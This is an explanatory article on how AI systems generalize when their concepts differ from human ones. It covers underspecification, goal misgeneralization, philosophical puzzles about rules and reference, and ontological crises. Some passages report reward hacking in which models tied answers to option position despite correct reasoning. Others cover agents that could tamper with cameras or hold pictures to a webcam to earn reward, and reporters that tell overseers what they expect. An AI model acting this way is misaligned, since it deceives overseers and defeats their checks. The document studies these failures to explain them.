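# Specifying how AI systems should generalize when they do not share human concepts

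## What it means to specify a generalization across a gap in concepts

People who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system can describe only a small part of what they want from it. They give it examples, feedback and instructions, and it must then generalize by applying what it learned to cases nobody described. Some failures to generalize as intended have ordinary causes, such as too little data. A more basic difficulty is that the system may group things differently from the people who instruct it. Two ways of grouping can agree on every example and differ on the first unfamiliar case. Specifying a generalization across this gap means supplying enough information, beyond the examples, to determine how people intend the examples to extend to new cases, for a system that may not share their concepts.

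Suppose a parent points at three brown dogs and says "dog" each time. The child could take the word to mean dogs or brown animals, since both fit the examples. Machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the observation that a training set fixes behaviour only on the inputs it contains, while infinitely many functions agree on those inputs and differ on others. When many different behaviours fit everything the designers supplied, the behaviour is underspecified.

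D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the term a narrower technical meaning. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that score about equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. They retrained systems for tasks such as medical imaging and language processing, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting state. The retrained systems scored about the same on ordinary tests but performed differently on "stress tests" with deliberately altered inputs.

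A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. A child who expects names to refer to kinds of animal, rather than colours, will learn what "dog" means from seeing three brown dogs. AISI traces a neural network's inductive bias to design choices that include the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) and the order of the training material.

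### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose every object has $k$ yes-or-no features, and every object in training has either all of them or none. Those with all the features get the label "yes" and those with none get "no". Training then includes only two of the $2^k$ possible combinations of features. A rule can give either label to each of the other $2^k - 2$ combinations without contradicting any example, so $2^{(2^k - 2)}$ different rules fit the data perfectly.

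| Features that always agree | Combinations never seen | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 |

With two features, "yellow" and "line-shaped", the four rules are: accept anything yellow, accept any line, accept only yellow lines, and accept anything that is yellow or a line. Each further example that shows a new combination of features halves the number of remaining rules. Examples alone would therefore have to cover all 14 unseen combinations to determine the rule for four features, and all 1,048,574 for twenty.

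Nobody supplies that many, and real learners rarely need them, because their biases favour a few of the rules over the rest. But those biases may favour the wrong rules. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by reward in simple video games. In one game, the coin that earned the reward always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training.

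A second game from the same research almost exactly matches the two-feature case in the table. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

### The choice depends on the learner's own features

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and traced the agent's choice to how it receives colour, rather than to a preference for colour over shape. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, so yellow is not a basic feature for it. A yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids, and an agent can find its goal through either. When they had to choose between a red line and a green line on a black background,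 the agents split roughly evenly, although their training had differed only in the random seed.

The table's row for two features therefore fits a person, for whom the features are colour and shape, but not the agent. The agent has at least three features ("present in red", "present in green" and shape), which give 64 rules, and it need never single out "yellow", which is a combination of the first two. This account is incomplete, because an agent's choice between red and green lines explained only about half of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2$ of 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

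Networks do not favour colour in general, either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents on objects of various shapes and colours, most of them on one goal and then another, and found that shape influenced generalization more strongly than colour. The agents' choices were also consistent, although training did not require this. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from the first stage of training still affected the agents' choices after the second, so a designer who knows only the latest training task is missing part of what determines how an agent will generalize.

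A learner can also have the right feature and fail to use it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), a study of the language model RoBERTa, distinguishes extracting a linguistic feature from favouring it when generalizing, which requires extraction but does not follow from it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) also distinguishes a feature's "availability", or how easily a network can extract and use it, from how well it predicts the answer. Sometimes the favoured feature is the one a person would have picked. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) found that GPT-3 models generalized by sentiment when sentiment and punctuation explained the examples equally well. Strong preferences of this kind were hard to override, even with an explicit instruction.

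Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) provide the clearest recent case in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained language models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and reached only 31% accuracy, compared with 82% when it was trained on shuffled options. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn this shortcut, though size alone did not predict which models would avoid it. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning and then selected A anyway. Qwen2.5-3B did this on about 66% of test questions as judged by another language model, and on 19% according to a simple check of the final number. These models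 had the concept of a correct answer, but training had tied their choice to the option's position, so a better translation of "correct" would not have helped.

### Three ways for concepts to differ

A concept is a way of grouping cases that a person or system uses to predict, judge or act. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, add that it should be possible to teach a concept to others, who can then use it. For example, somebody who has learned what a beak is can use it to identify birds. An ontology is the set of concepts with which someone models the world. A tomato is a vegetable in a cook's ontology and a fruit in a botanist's. Many concepts stand for latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. A shopper who presses and smells a melon, for instance, is estimating the latent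 variable of ripeness. Neural networks also form internal quantities of this sort, but they are unlabeled.

In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compares two ontologies using overlapping circles. Circle H holds the concepts that humans have, and circle M holds the machine's. Kim introduces the picture with two people from different cultures. The Korean word *jeong* names an attachment that is stronger than liking, weaker than love, never romantic, and grows only with time. To explain it properly, Kim would have to teach the listener a good deal about Korean culture. Kim expects less overlap between people and machines, which do not share families or a wish to survive.

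The part of H outside M contains the concepts that people have and the machine lacks. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) attribute a pedestrian's death to such a gap, saying that the self-driving Uber that killed the pedestrian had no concept of crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Without that concept, an instruction to watch for people crossing would not have helped the car in such cases.

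The part of M outside H holds concepts that only the machine has. Kim's example is move 37 in the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Players can explain the move at length in hindsight but still do not know how to generalize it. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and showed examples of them to four grandmasters, who then got better at finding the program's moves in new positions. This is good evidence that people can learn some of these concepts, although according to Kim there were others that none of the four learned.

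In the remaining kind of gap, both sides use one word for different groupings. The circles have no obvious place for this gap, because the word is in the overlap but the groupings are not. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to apply "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. This gap is probably the hardest of the three to notice, since a missing word at least causes a visible breakdown, while a shared one lets the conversation continue. The mismatch can occur without either side making an error. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) describes a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person had bold shapes and very little text in mind, but the AI agent produced bright colours and cartoons, which is also a fair reading of the request.

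People and models also group things differently when no instruction is involved. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a test in which people and vision models choose the odd one out of three pictures. When shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

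The phrase "the human concept" is also a simplification, because people's concepts differ. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of similarity and features for everyday words and estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning in the population. People were mostly unaware of this and assumed that others meant what they did. A designer who matches a system's concepts to one person's may therefore still leave a gap between the system and someone else. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems both need new words.

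### Neither a clash of values nor a missing fact

Concept gaps are easy to confuse with other kinds of disagreement. Rane and colleagues use a well-known finding about young children, who believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. If such a child and an adult try to share juice fairly, both may want equal shares, so their values agree. The child also knows the relevant fact, having seen the pouring. But the child lacks the concept of volume, and so takes "equal" to mean equal height.

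An adult who has the concept but has not seen how much went into each glass lacks only a fact, which a measuring jug can supply. Two adults who agree on every volume may still disagree about values, for example if one of them thinks the older child deserves more. The practical test for a gap in concepts is whether the parties can state their difference in terms that both understand. If they can, they have a question of fact or of value, and evidence or argument can help resolve it. Otherwise, more evidence may do little, because each side will sort it into its own categories.

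Values and concepts are harder to separate in real instructions. "Be fair" and "avoid harm" each express a value and rely on a concept, and Kim places values themselves inside the circles, so people may care about something that the machine cannot yet represent. From the outside, such a system could look much like one with bad values. The remedies differ, though, because more reward for fairness will not teach a learner the concept of volume unless the training also includes cases where greater height does not mean greater volume.

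### Generalization as process, product and operation

*Aligning generalization between humans and machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three senses of "generalization": the process of forming a general concept or rule, the product of that process, and the operation of applying the product to new cases (the "operator"). The child who hears "dog" three times goes through the process and ends up with a product, some concept of a dog. Calling the neighbour's poodle a dog is the operation.

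On their account, people and machines differ in the process, product and operation of generalization. People abstract from a few cases, using background knowledge about how objects and other people behave, and they look for causes. Statistical learners, including neural networks, extract correlations from large amounts of data. People tend to form a sparse concept or rule that they can combine with others, whereas machines form a statistical pattern or a probability distribution. People apply their concepts to distant domains by analogy. Statistical systems do best near their training data, and the main mathematical guarantees cover only new cases drawn from the same distribution as that data.

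Ilievski and colleagues hold that people and machines can work together as long as the results line up with human concepts, even if the process differs. They make an exception for disagreements. If an AI system diagnoses one type of tumour and the doctor another, somebody has to compare the concepts and relations behind the two answers. The counting example suggests another reason to examine more than the results. Matching answers show agreement only on the cases that somebody checked, and a great many products can agree on those.

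Stephen Downes, who has long argued that people and neural networks learn in much the same way, objects that the contrast relies on criticism of older machine learning, including a theorem from 1997. He complains that, for newer generative systems, the claim changes from "machines cannot generalize" to "nobody knows how they do it". The objection has some force, because Ilievski and colleagues grant that large language models can learn new tasks from a few examples, which blurs their contrast between the two processes. But a gap in concepts does not require different ways of learning. The maze agents all learned by the same procedure and still ended up with different goals, and a learner that receives colour as three separate grids builds concepts from different material than a person who sees yellow.

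## Why examples and definitions leave generalization open

The maze agents could generalize differently from the same training partly because they could learn to rely on different features. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued for the stronger claim that no finite set of examples and definitions can by itself determine how to treat new cases. Their argument has four premises.

1. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and those rules disagree about other cases.
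2. To choose among the rules, a learner needs a standard for which cases are alike.
3. Two learners need not have the same standard.
4. A definition or an explanation consists of further signs, which the learner must also interpret.

If all four hold, a finite instruction determines how a learner should generalize only in combination with something the learner already has. People usually understand each other, so on this view they must rely on more than their words.

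### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example of rival rules in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green, and choose some future date, $t$. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green. But "all emeralds are green" implies that an emerald first examined after $t$ will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue. The second rule doesn't require any emerald to change colour, since the later ones could have been blue all along.

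Goodman argues that "grue" seems artificial, with a date hidden in its definition, only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". Suppose "bleen" applies to things examined before $t$ that are blue, and to things not examined before $t$ that are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", and could object that "green" is artificial because its definition contains a date.

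Counting the rules that fit a set of examples requires a fixed list of features, and Goodman's example shows that the examples don't determine that list either. His word "grue" applies to things first observed before time $t$ if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. More green emeralds observed before $t$ would not rule out grue, because each of them is also grue. A green emerald first observed after $t$ would rule it out, but a similar word with a later date would still fit. The learner therefore needs some reason to think that a green emerald tomorrow would resemble today's emeralds more than a blue one would.

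Goodman found that basis in habit. People have made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue", so "green" is, in Goodman's term, better entrenched. This describes human practice fairly well, but entrenchment depends on a history of use that a new learner may not share. A language model trained on human text may absorb much of that history, but the maze agents had none of it.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

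In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist working out an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit", asks "Gavagai?" in many other situations, and notes when the speaker agrees. Suppose the speaker agrees exactly when an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". All the evidence then fits the linguist's guess, but the word "gavagai" may still not refer to rabbits. It could refer to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to rabbit parts that are still attached, because these are present whenever a rabbit is.

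Pointing at a rabbit does not settle whether "gavagai" means a rabbit, a stage of a rabbit or a part of one, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at the other two. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one requires a translation of "the same as", and the local phrase might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". With enough changes to the translations of other words, each reading of "gavagai" can be made to fit the speaker's answers. Quine argued more generally that one could remap all of a speaker's sentences onto one another without changing any of the speaker's dispositions to speak, even though the paired sentences were not equivalent in any plausible sense. A linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" is assuming that the speaker divides up the world much as English speakers do.

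Not everyone accepts that the rival dictionaries work. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, cites proposed counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, along with later repairs. One possible problem arises when words are combined. A brown rabbit with a white tail has a white part, so "white gavagai" should be true of it if "gavagai" means rabbit parts and false if it means rabbits. A defender of Quine can answer that "white" here means "part of a white rabbit", but this makes the dictionary stranger. If the rival dictionaries work only when they are made more complicated, a learner that prefers simple translations has some protection against them.

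Another of Quine's examples, which involves no translation, concerns an old American five-cent coin with a Native American's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. A novice and an expert both believe that every "Indian nickel" is a "buffalo nickel". Then somebody shows them a coin with the usual head but a different design on the back. The novice concludes that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, and the expert concludes that the coin is a fake. They had agreed about every coin they had handled but had different standards for judging a new one.

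### Plus and quus

A teacher who sees the trouble with examples will naturally add an explanation. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that this does not help. Take somebody who has done many sums, all with numbers below 57, and who now meets 68 + 57 for the first time. The answer seems to be 125. A sceptic replies that it should be 5, because by "plus" this person always meant another function, "quus":

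$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has done so far fits both functions. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quotes Kripke's diagnosis that the person has had "only a finite number of examples" of the function.

The person might explain that you add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the person has also counted only finitely many heaps. The sceptic can say that "count" meant "quount", which gives the usual number unless one of the two original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5. The sceptic can also reinterpret any words the person uses to explain "count". Kripke drew the argument from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose paradox was that "no course of action could be determined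 by a rule", because any action fits the rule under some interpretation.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists ten kinds of fact that might make "plus" mean plus, all of which the sceptic rejects. One is a person's dispositions, such as being disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. The sceptic objects that dispositions are finite too, so they also fit a function that matches addition for all numbers small enough for a person to add and gives 5 for the rest. Dispositions also include mistakes. Someone who reliably answers 10 to "6 + 5" would count as following some other rule correctly, when the natural thing to say is that they add badly. Kripke's main complaint is that a disposition describes what people will do, whereas a meaning is supposed to determine what they ought to do.

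Unlike a person, a neural network has weights that, once training ends, determine how it will respond to any input it can take, including inputs nobody will ever try. If the system adds randomness, the weights determine the probability of each response. They do not determine which responses are mistakes, because that depends on what the designers meant. For example, nothing in the weights of the coin game agent marked running past the coin as a failure.

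Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that there is any fact about what the person meant. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, defends this as the standard reading, on which even an omniscient being could find no such fact. Hannah Ginsborg instead reads the argument as depending on a step about what the person can know. Many philosophers reject the sceptic's conclusion, and Martin Kusch, who defends Kripke, grants that no other recent book in English-language philosophy has attracted as much criticism. Teaching an AI system raises a more modest problem, which most of that criticism does not address. Even if some fact makes it true that the teacher means plus, the learner still receives only the sums and the explanation, and both fit quus.

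### Reinterpreting every sentence

Hilary Putnam gave the argument a mathematical form in "Models and Reality" (1980) and *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). In logic, an interpretation assigns a thing to each name and a set of things to each descriptive word. "The diamond is hard" is true if the thing assigned to "the diamond" belongs to the set assigned to "hard". We can shuffle the things and adjust every assignment to match. In a world that contains only a diamond, an egg and a glass lamp, for example, we could replace the diamond with the egg, the egg with the lamp and the lamp with the diamond.

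| Word | Intended interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the egg |
| "the egg" | the egg | the lamp |
| "the lamp" | the lamp | the diamond |
| "hard" | the diamond and the lamp | the egg and the diamond |
| "fragile" | the egg and the lamp | the lamp and the diamond |

"The diamond is hard" stays true, because the egg now belongs to the set for "hard". "The diamond is fragile" stays false. In general, if $\pi$ is the shuffle, $a$ belongs to $P$ exactly when $\pi(a)$ belongs to $\pi(P)$, so every sentence built from these words keeps its truth value. With three named things, there are $3! = 6$ such interpretations, and with ten there are 3,628,800. Unlike Goodman's rival rules, which give different predictions about later emeralds, these interpretations give the same truth value to every possible sentence.

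Putnam also argued from a theorem of logic that even an ideal theory, one that passes every test people could run, is true under some interpretation in any world with the right number of things. One objection is that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and an interpreter can change what "cause" refers to, as with every other word.

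A post on an online AI alignment forum applies this reasoning to questioning neural networks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the source of the problem it addresses, describes a network that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look good whatever happens, and the network may represent the tampering even though the pictures do not show it. Its designers could train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions about what the network represents. The post treats the human teacher's answers as a set of sentences, the inside of the network as the world they describe, and the reporter as a dictionary connecting the two. Training then amounts to searching for an interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true, and many interpretations do.

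An interpretation is dangerous when it matches the teacher where the teacher is wrong, whereas a shuffle that preserved the truth of every sentence would not harm someone who only read the answers. Suppose a thief swaps a diamond in a vault for a glass copy, and the teacher, who sees only the camera picture, marks "the diamond is in the vault" as true. If the network represents the theft, the intended interpretation makes that sentence false. An interpretation that connects "diamond" to whatever looks like a diamond on camera makes it true, so training will favour that one. A human informant could object to this translation, but the network gives no such feedback.

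According to the post, more answers and a penalty for complicated dictionaries would remove many accidental matches, but both would still leave reporters that work out what the teacher would say and then construct an interpretation of the network under which that answer is true. These reporters are called "Gödelizers" after Kurt Gödel, whose completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. In practice, a Gödelizer would be little better than a human simulator, which predicts what a human observer would say.

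The argument shows that such reporters are possible but gives no evidence that training would produce one. It also treats networks as though they stored neat propositions, and a reporter that builds a new dictionary to justify each answer looks more complicated than one that just predicts the teacher. Still, the argument is right that agreement with checked answers is weak evidence for the intended interpretation. The author proposes training the reporter on the work of experts who study the network's internal structure, and following each of the network's concepts from the point in training where it first forms. This proposal is modeled on how names work. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846, which nobody could work out just from knowing which sentences are true.

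### Labels that trade places

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give a much smaller example of the same difficulty. They call a model interpretable to a person if translating its output into human terms always gives the same answer that the person would work out from the translated input. Checking this on every black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels would take $2^{100}$ comparisons, or about $10^{30}$, so they compare a small number of concepts instead. A translation between concepts is sound if anything that fits the original label also fits the translated one. Translating "red" as "rubrum", the Latin for red, is sound, but translating it as "unum" (one) is not.

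A hypothetical model sorts pictures of the digits 0 and 1 under Latin labels and then decides whether the digit is even. It puts zeros under "unum" (one) and ones under "nulla" (none), and it correctly labels zeros "par" (even). Translating "unum" as "zero", "nulla" as "one" and "par" as "even" is sound. For every picture, translating the digit label and then judging evenness gives the same answer as letting the model judge evenness and then translating its answer. But the model uses "unum" and "nulla" with their dictionary meanings swapped.

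Somebody who read those labels with an ordinary Latin dictionary would be misled, though in this case the model's calling a "one" even would reveal the swap. That clue disappears if the model instead has to say whether two pictures show different digits, because swapping the labels for 0 and 1 then leaves every final answer the same. The swap would show up only if somebody corrected a label by hand, which models of this kind allow, and the correction turned a right answer into a wrong one.

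Barbiero and colleagues conclude that when the data and the model allow several sound translations, identifying the intended one requires more information. Designers can fix the translation before training, or test afterwards what each of the model's internal quantities tracks and relabel them accordingly. In the digit example, a single labelled zero would be enough because the labels can be swapped in only one way. The philosophers' cases are harder because nobody has a complete list of the alternatives.

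### Where the argument can give way

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine explained why people agree as much as they do by arguing that humans have an inborn standard of similarity, by which green things resemble each other more than grue things do. He attributed the standard's success to natural selection, since creatures whose sense of similarity led to bad predictions tended to die before reproducing. This undercuts the premise that two learners need not share a standard, but only for learners with a common ancestry. Quine still accepted that examples alone don't determine the right generalization, so something in the learner has to determine it.

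AI systems have no such ancestry. Their training rewards good predictions, often about material that people produced, and some evidence suggests that different models converge on similar concepts. But Quine also pointed out that colour dominates our inborn standard of similarity yet matters little in physics, and that science has replaced many inborn groupings with ones that predict better. A system under strong pressure to predict could move away from human groupings for the same reason.

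In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), David Lewis replies that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. On his view, when several interpretations fit people's use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural candidate, so "green" refers to green rather than grue, and "plus" to plus rather than quus. Lewis argues that Putnam can't avoid this constraint by reinterpreting the word "natural", because the constraint comes from the world and applies whether or not anyone states it. This view contradicts the claim that only a learner's own sense of similarity can decide between the rules. It also stops the regress of explanations, since the last word in the chain doesn't get its meaning from another word.

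Even if Lewis is right about what words mean, a learner can still get them wrong. A network biased towards other features will generalize by those features, and Lewis's theory only justifies calling the result a mistake. A bias towards simple rules might steer the network towards natural properties, but which rules count as simple depends on the features it starts with, as Goodman's two vocabularies show. Many words in real instructions also don't name very natural properties. "Fair", "weed" and "suitable for a five-year-old" depend on human interests, so naturalness probably helps least with the concepts that designers most need to convey.

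A more practical reply is to accept all four premises but deny that the conclusion matters much. Two parties need to agree only on the cases that will arise and make a difference. If nobody ever adds numbers above 56, a calculator that computes quus is as good as one that computes plus, and a hunter who hears "Gavagai!" can catch the rabbit without knowing whether the word applies to its parts. Kripke's Wittgenstein reaches a similar position. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, on his account people may say that a newcomer means plus once the newcomer's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. They can also change their minds, as in Miller's example of someone who seems to be adding 2 each time but, on reaching 1,000, confidently continues with 1,004 and 1,008.

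How much this reassures a designer depends on which cases have been checked. If a system agrees with people on all 3,000 cases drawn at random from its future work, the designer can be 95% confident that it would disagree on at most about 0.1% of such cases. A system that handles a million cases a day could still disagree on 1,000 of them, and a random sample this small will probably miss a rare case with very high stakes. The estimate also holds only if future cases resemble the sample, unlike the altered inputs in D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests.

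## Carrying a goal into a different model of the world

Checks on past cases can also become outdated when the system changes how it models the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

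### The diamond maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, poses a deliberately simple version of the problem. The task is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the task avoids most disputes about values. But the designers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or where to find carbon in the system's model of the world. The ontology identification problem is how to connect the goal to the right things despite these two difficulties.

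Finding carbon in the model is hard because a model can predict well without any part labelled "carbon". Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. The designers know the format of webcam data, so they can read a program's predictions about the agent's webcam, but they have no general way to read the number of diamonds from the program's inner workings. If they rewarded pictures of diamonds instead, the agent could earn the reward by holding them in front of its webcam.

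Suppose the designers avoid this difficulty by allowing only hypotheses that describe a universe of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is represented by the number 6, and the goal measures diamond by counting the 6s bonded to four other 6s. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic. When its experiments reveal nuclear and quantum physics, none of its hypotheses can describe them directly. The simplest one that still fits is that a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer and would give no value to diamonds in our universe.

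Adding quantum hypotheses would not help if the goal gave every quantum world a value of zero. An agent that was 99.9999% sure of quantum physics would still base every choice on the remaining 0.0001%, because its actions could affect its score only if quantum physics were false.

The sensible response is to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons, which Arbital calls "utility rebinding". Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons, and the original goal does not determine whether a crystal of it counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who have valued whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and then have to decide how much to value a creature with only some of those parts. A rule for rebinding could decide such moral questions without anyone noticing.

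A system would probably run into the problem well before it discovered new physics. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and designers who had located "diamond" in the old representation would have to locate it in the new one.

### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal automatically. Each model has a finite set of hidden states. When the agent takes an action $x$, the state changes with probabilities given by a matrix $T^x$. The agent then receives a sensor reading with probabilities, given by a matrix $A$, that depend on the new state. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ have different states but the same actions and readings.

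The designers have written a utility function $U$, which gives each old state a number for how desirable it is. The method needs a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. This map may be uncertain, so it gives each new state $s$ a probability $\phi(i \mid s)$ of matching each old state $i$. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of its matches:

$$(U \circ \phi)(s) = \sum_i \phi(i \mid s)\, U(i)$$

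To choose $\phi$, de Blanc adds a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. The map $\phi$ translates a new state into the old model, the old model predicts the result of an action, and $\psi$ translates that result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, so $\psi T_0^x \phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should also produce the right sensor readings.

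De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum p \log (p/q)$, where $P$ is the direct prediction and $Q$ is the one that goes through the maps. The divergence is zero if the two agree. If $P$ gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $Q$ gives each of them 0.5, it is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). The method adds up the divergences for all starting states and looks for the maps that minimize the total:

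$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows the paper's text.)

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the runs reached several different solutions. The table shows the best one, and its last column applies the same map to a goal de Blanc did not test.

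| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the goal in the paper, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. This goal was easy to translate because the right end has its own sensor reading. A goal of reaching the third square is harder to translate because that square has no reading of its own. In the old corridor it was both "third from the left" and "one step from the right end", but these descriptions pick out different squares in the new corridor. The map gives full value to the square next to the right end and about half to the third from the left, although nothing in the old goal favours either description.

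De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the end squares, but the middle square of the five returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc first attempt that would take too much computation for large models.

### What a partial match means

Suppose the old model of a diamond maximizer distinguishes only "diamond", with a utility of 1, from "not diamond", with a utility of 0. The new model has three states: a crystal of ordinary carbon, a crystal of carbon-14 and a piece of glass. The method maps them to "diamond" with probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, so their utilities are

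$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.6 could come from a test lamp, for example. Suppose the lamp lights up for 90% of diamonds and 10% of other things in the old model, and for 58% of carbon-14 crystals in the new one. A mixture of 60% "diamond" and 40% "not diamond" reproduces the 58% exactly, since $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. The 0.6 is therefore the weight on "diamond" that makes a mixture of old states match the new state. It does not express doubt about the crystal, because the new model already describes the crystal completely and no further measurement would move the 0.6 towards 0 or 1.

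Using the 0.6 as a utility requires some other interpretation. Perhaps a carbon-14 crystal is worth 60% as much as a diamond, or perhaps there is a 60% chance that the designers would count it as one. The two interpretations lead to different actions. Suppose the system can make either 100 ordinary diamonds or 200 carbon-14 crystals. The translated utilities are 100 and 120, so it makes the crystals. This is the right choice if each crystal is worth 0.6 of a diamond. If the 0.6 is instead the chance that the designers would count the crystals, the system should ask them first. It would make 200 crystals if they said yes and 100 diamonds if they said no, for an expected value of $0.6 \times 200 + 0.4 \times 100 = 160$.

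Arbital also recommends asking the programmers about ambiguous matches instead of optimizing a mixture of them, but this requires the system to identify the programmers. If its definition of a programmer also depends on carbon atoms, the discovery that makes it unclear what its goal refers to could also leave it unable to tell whom to ask.

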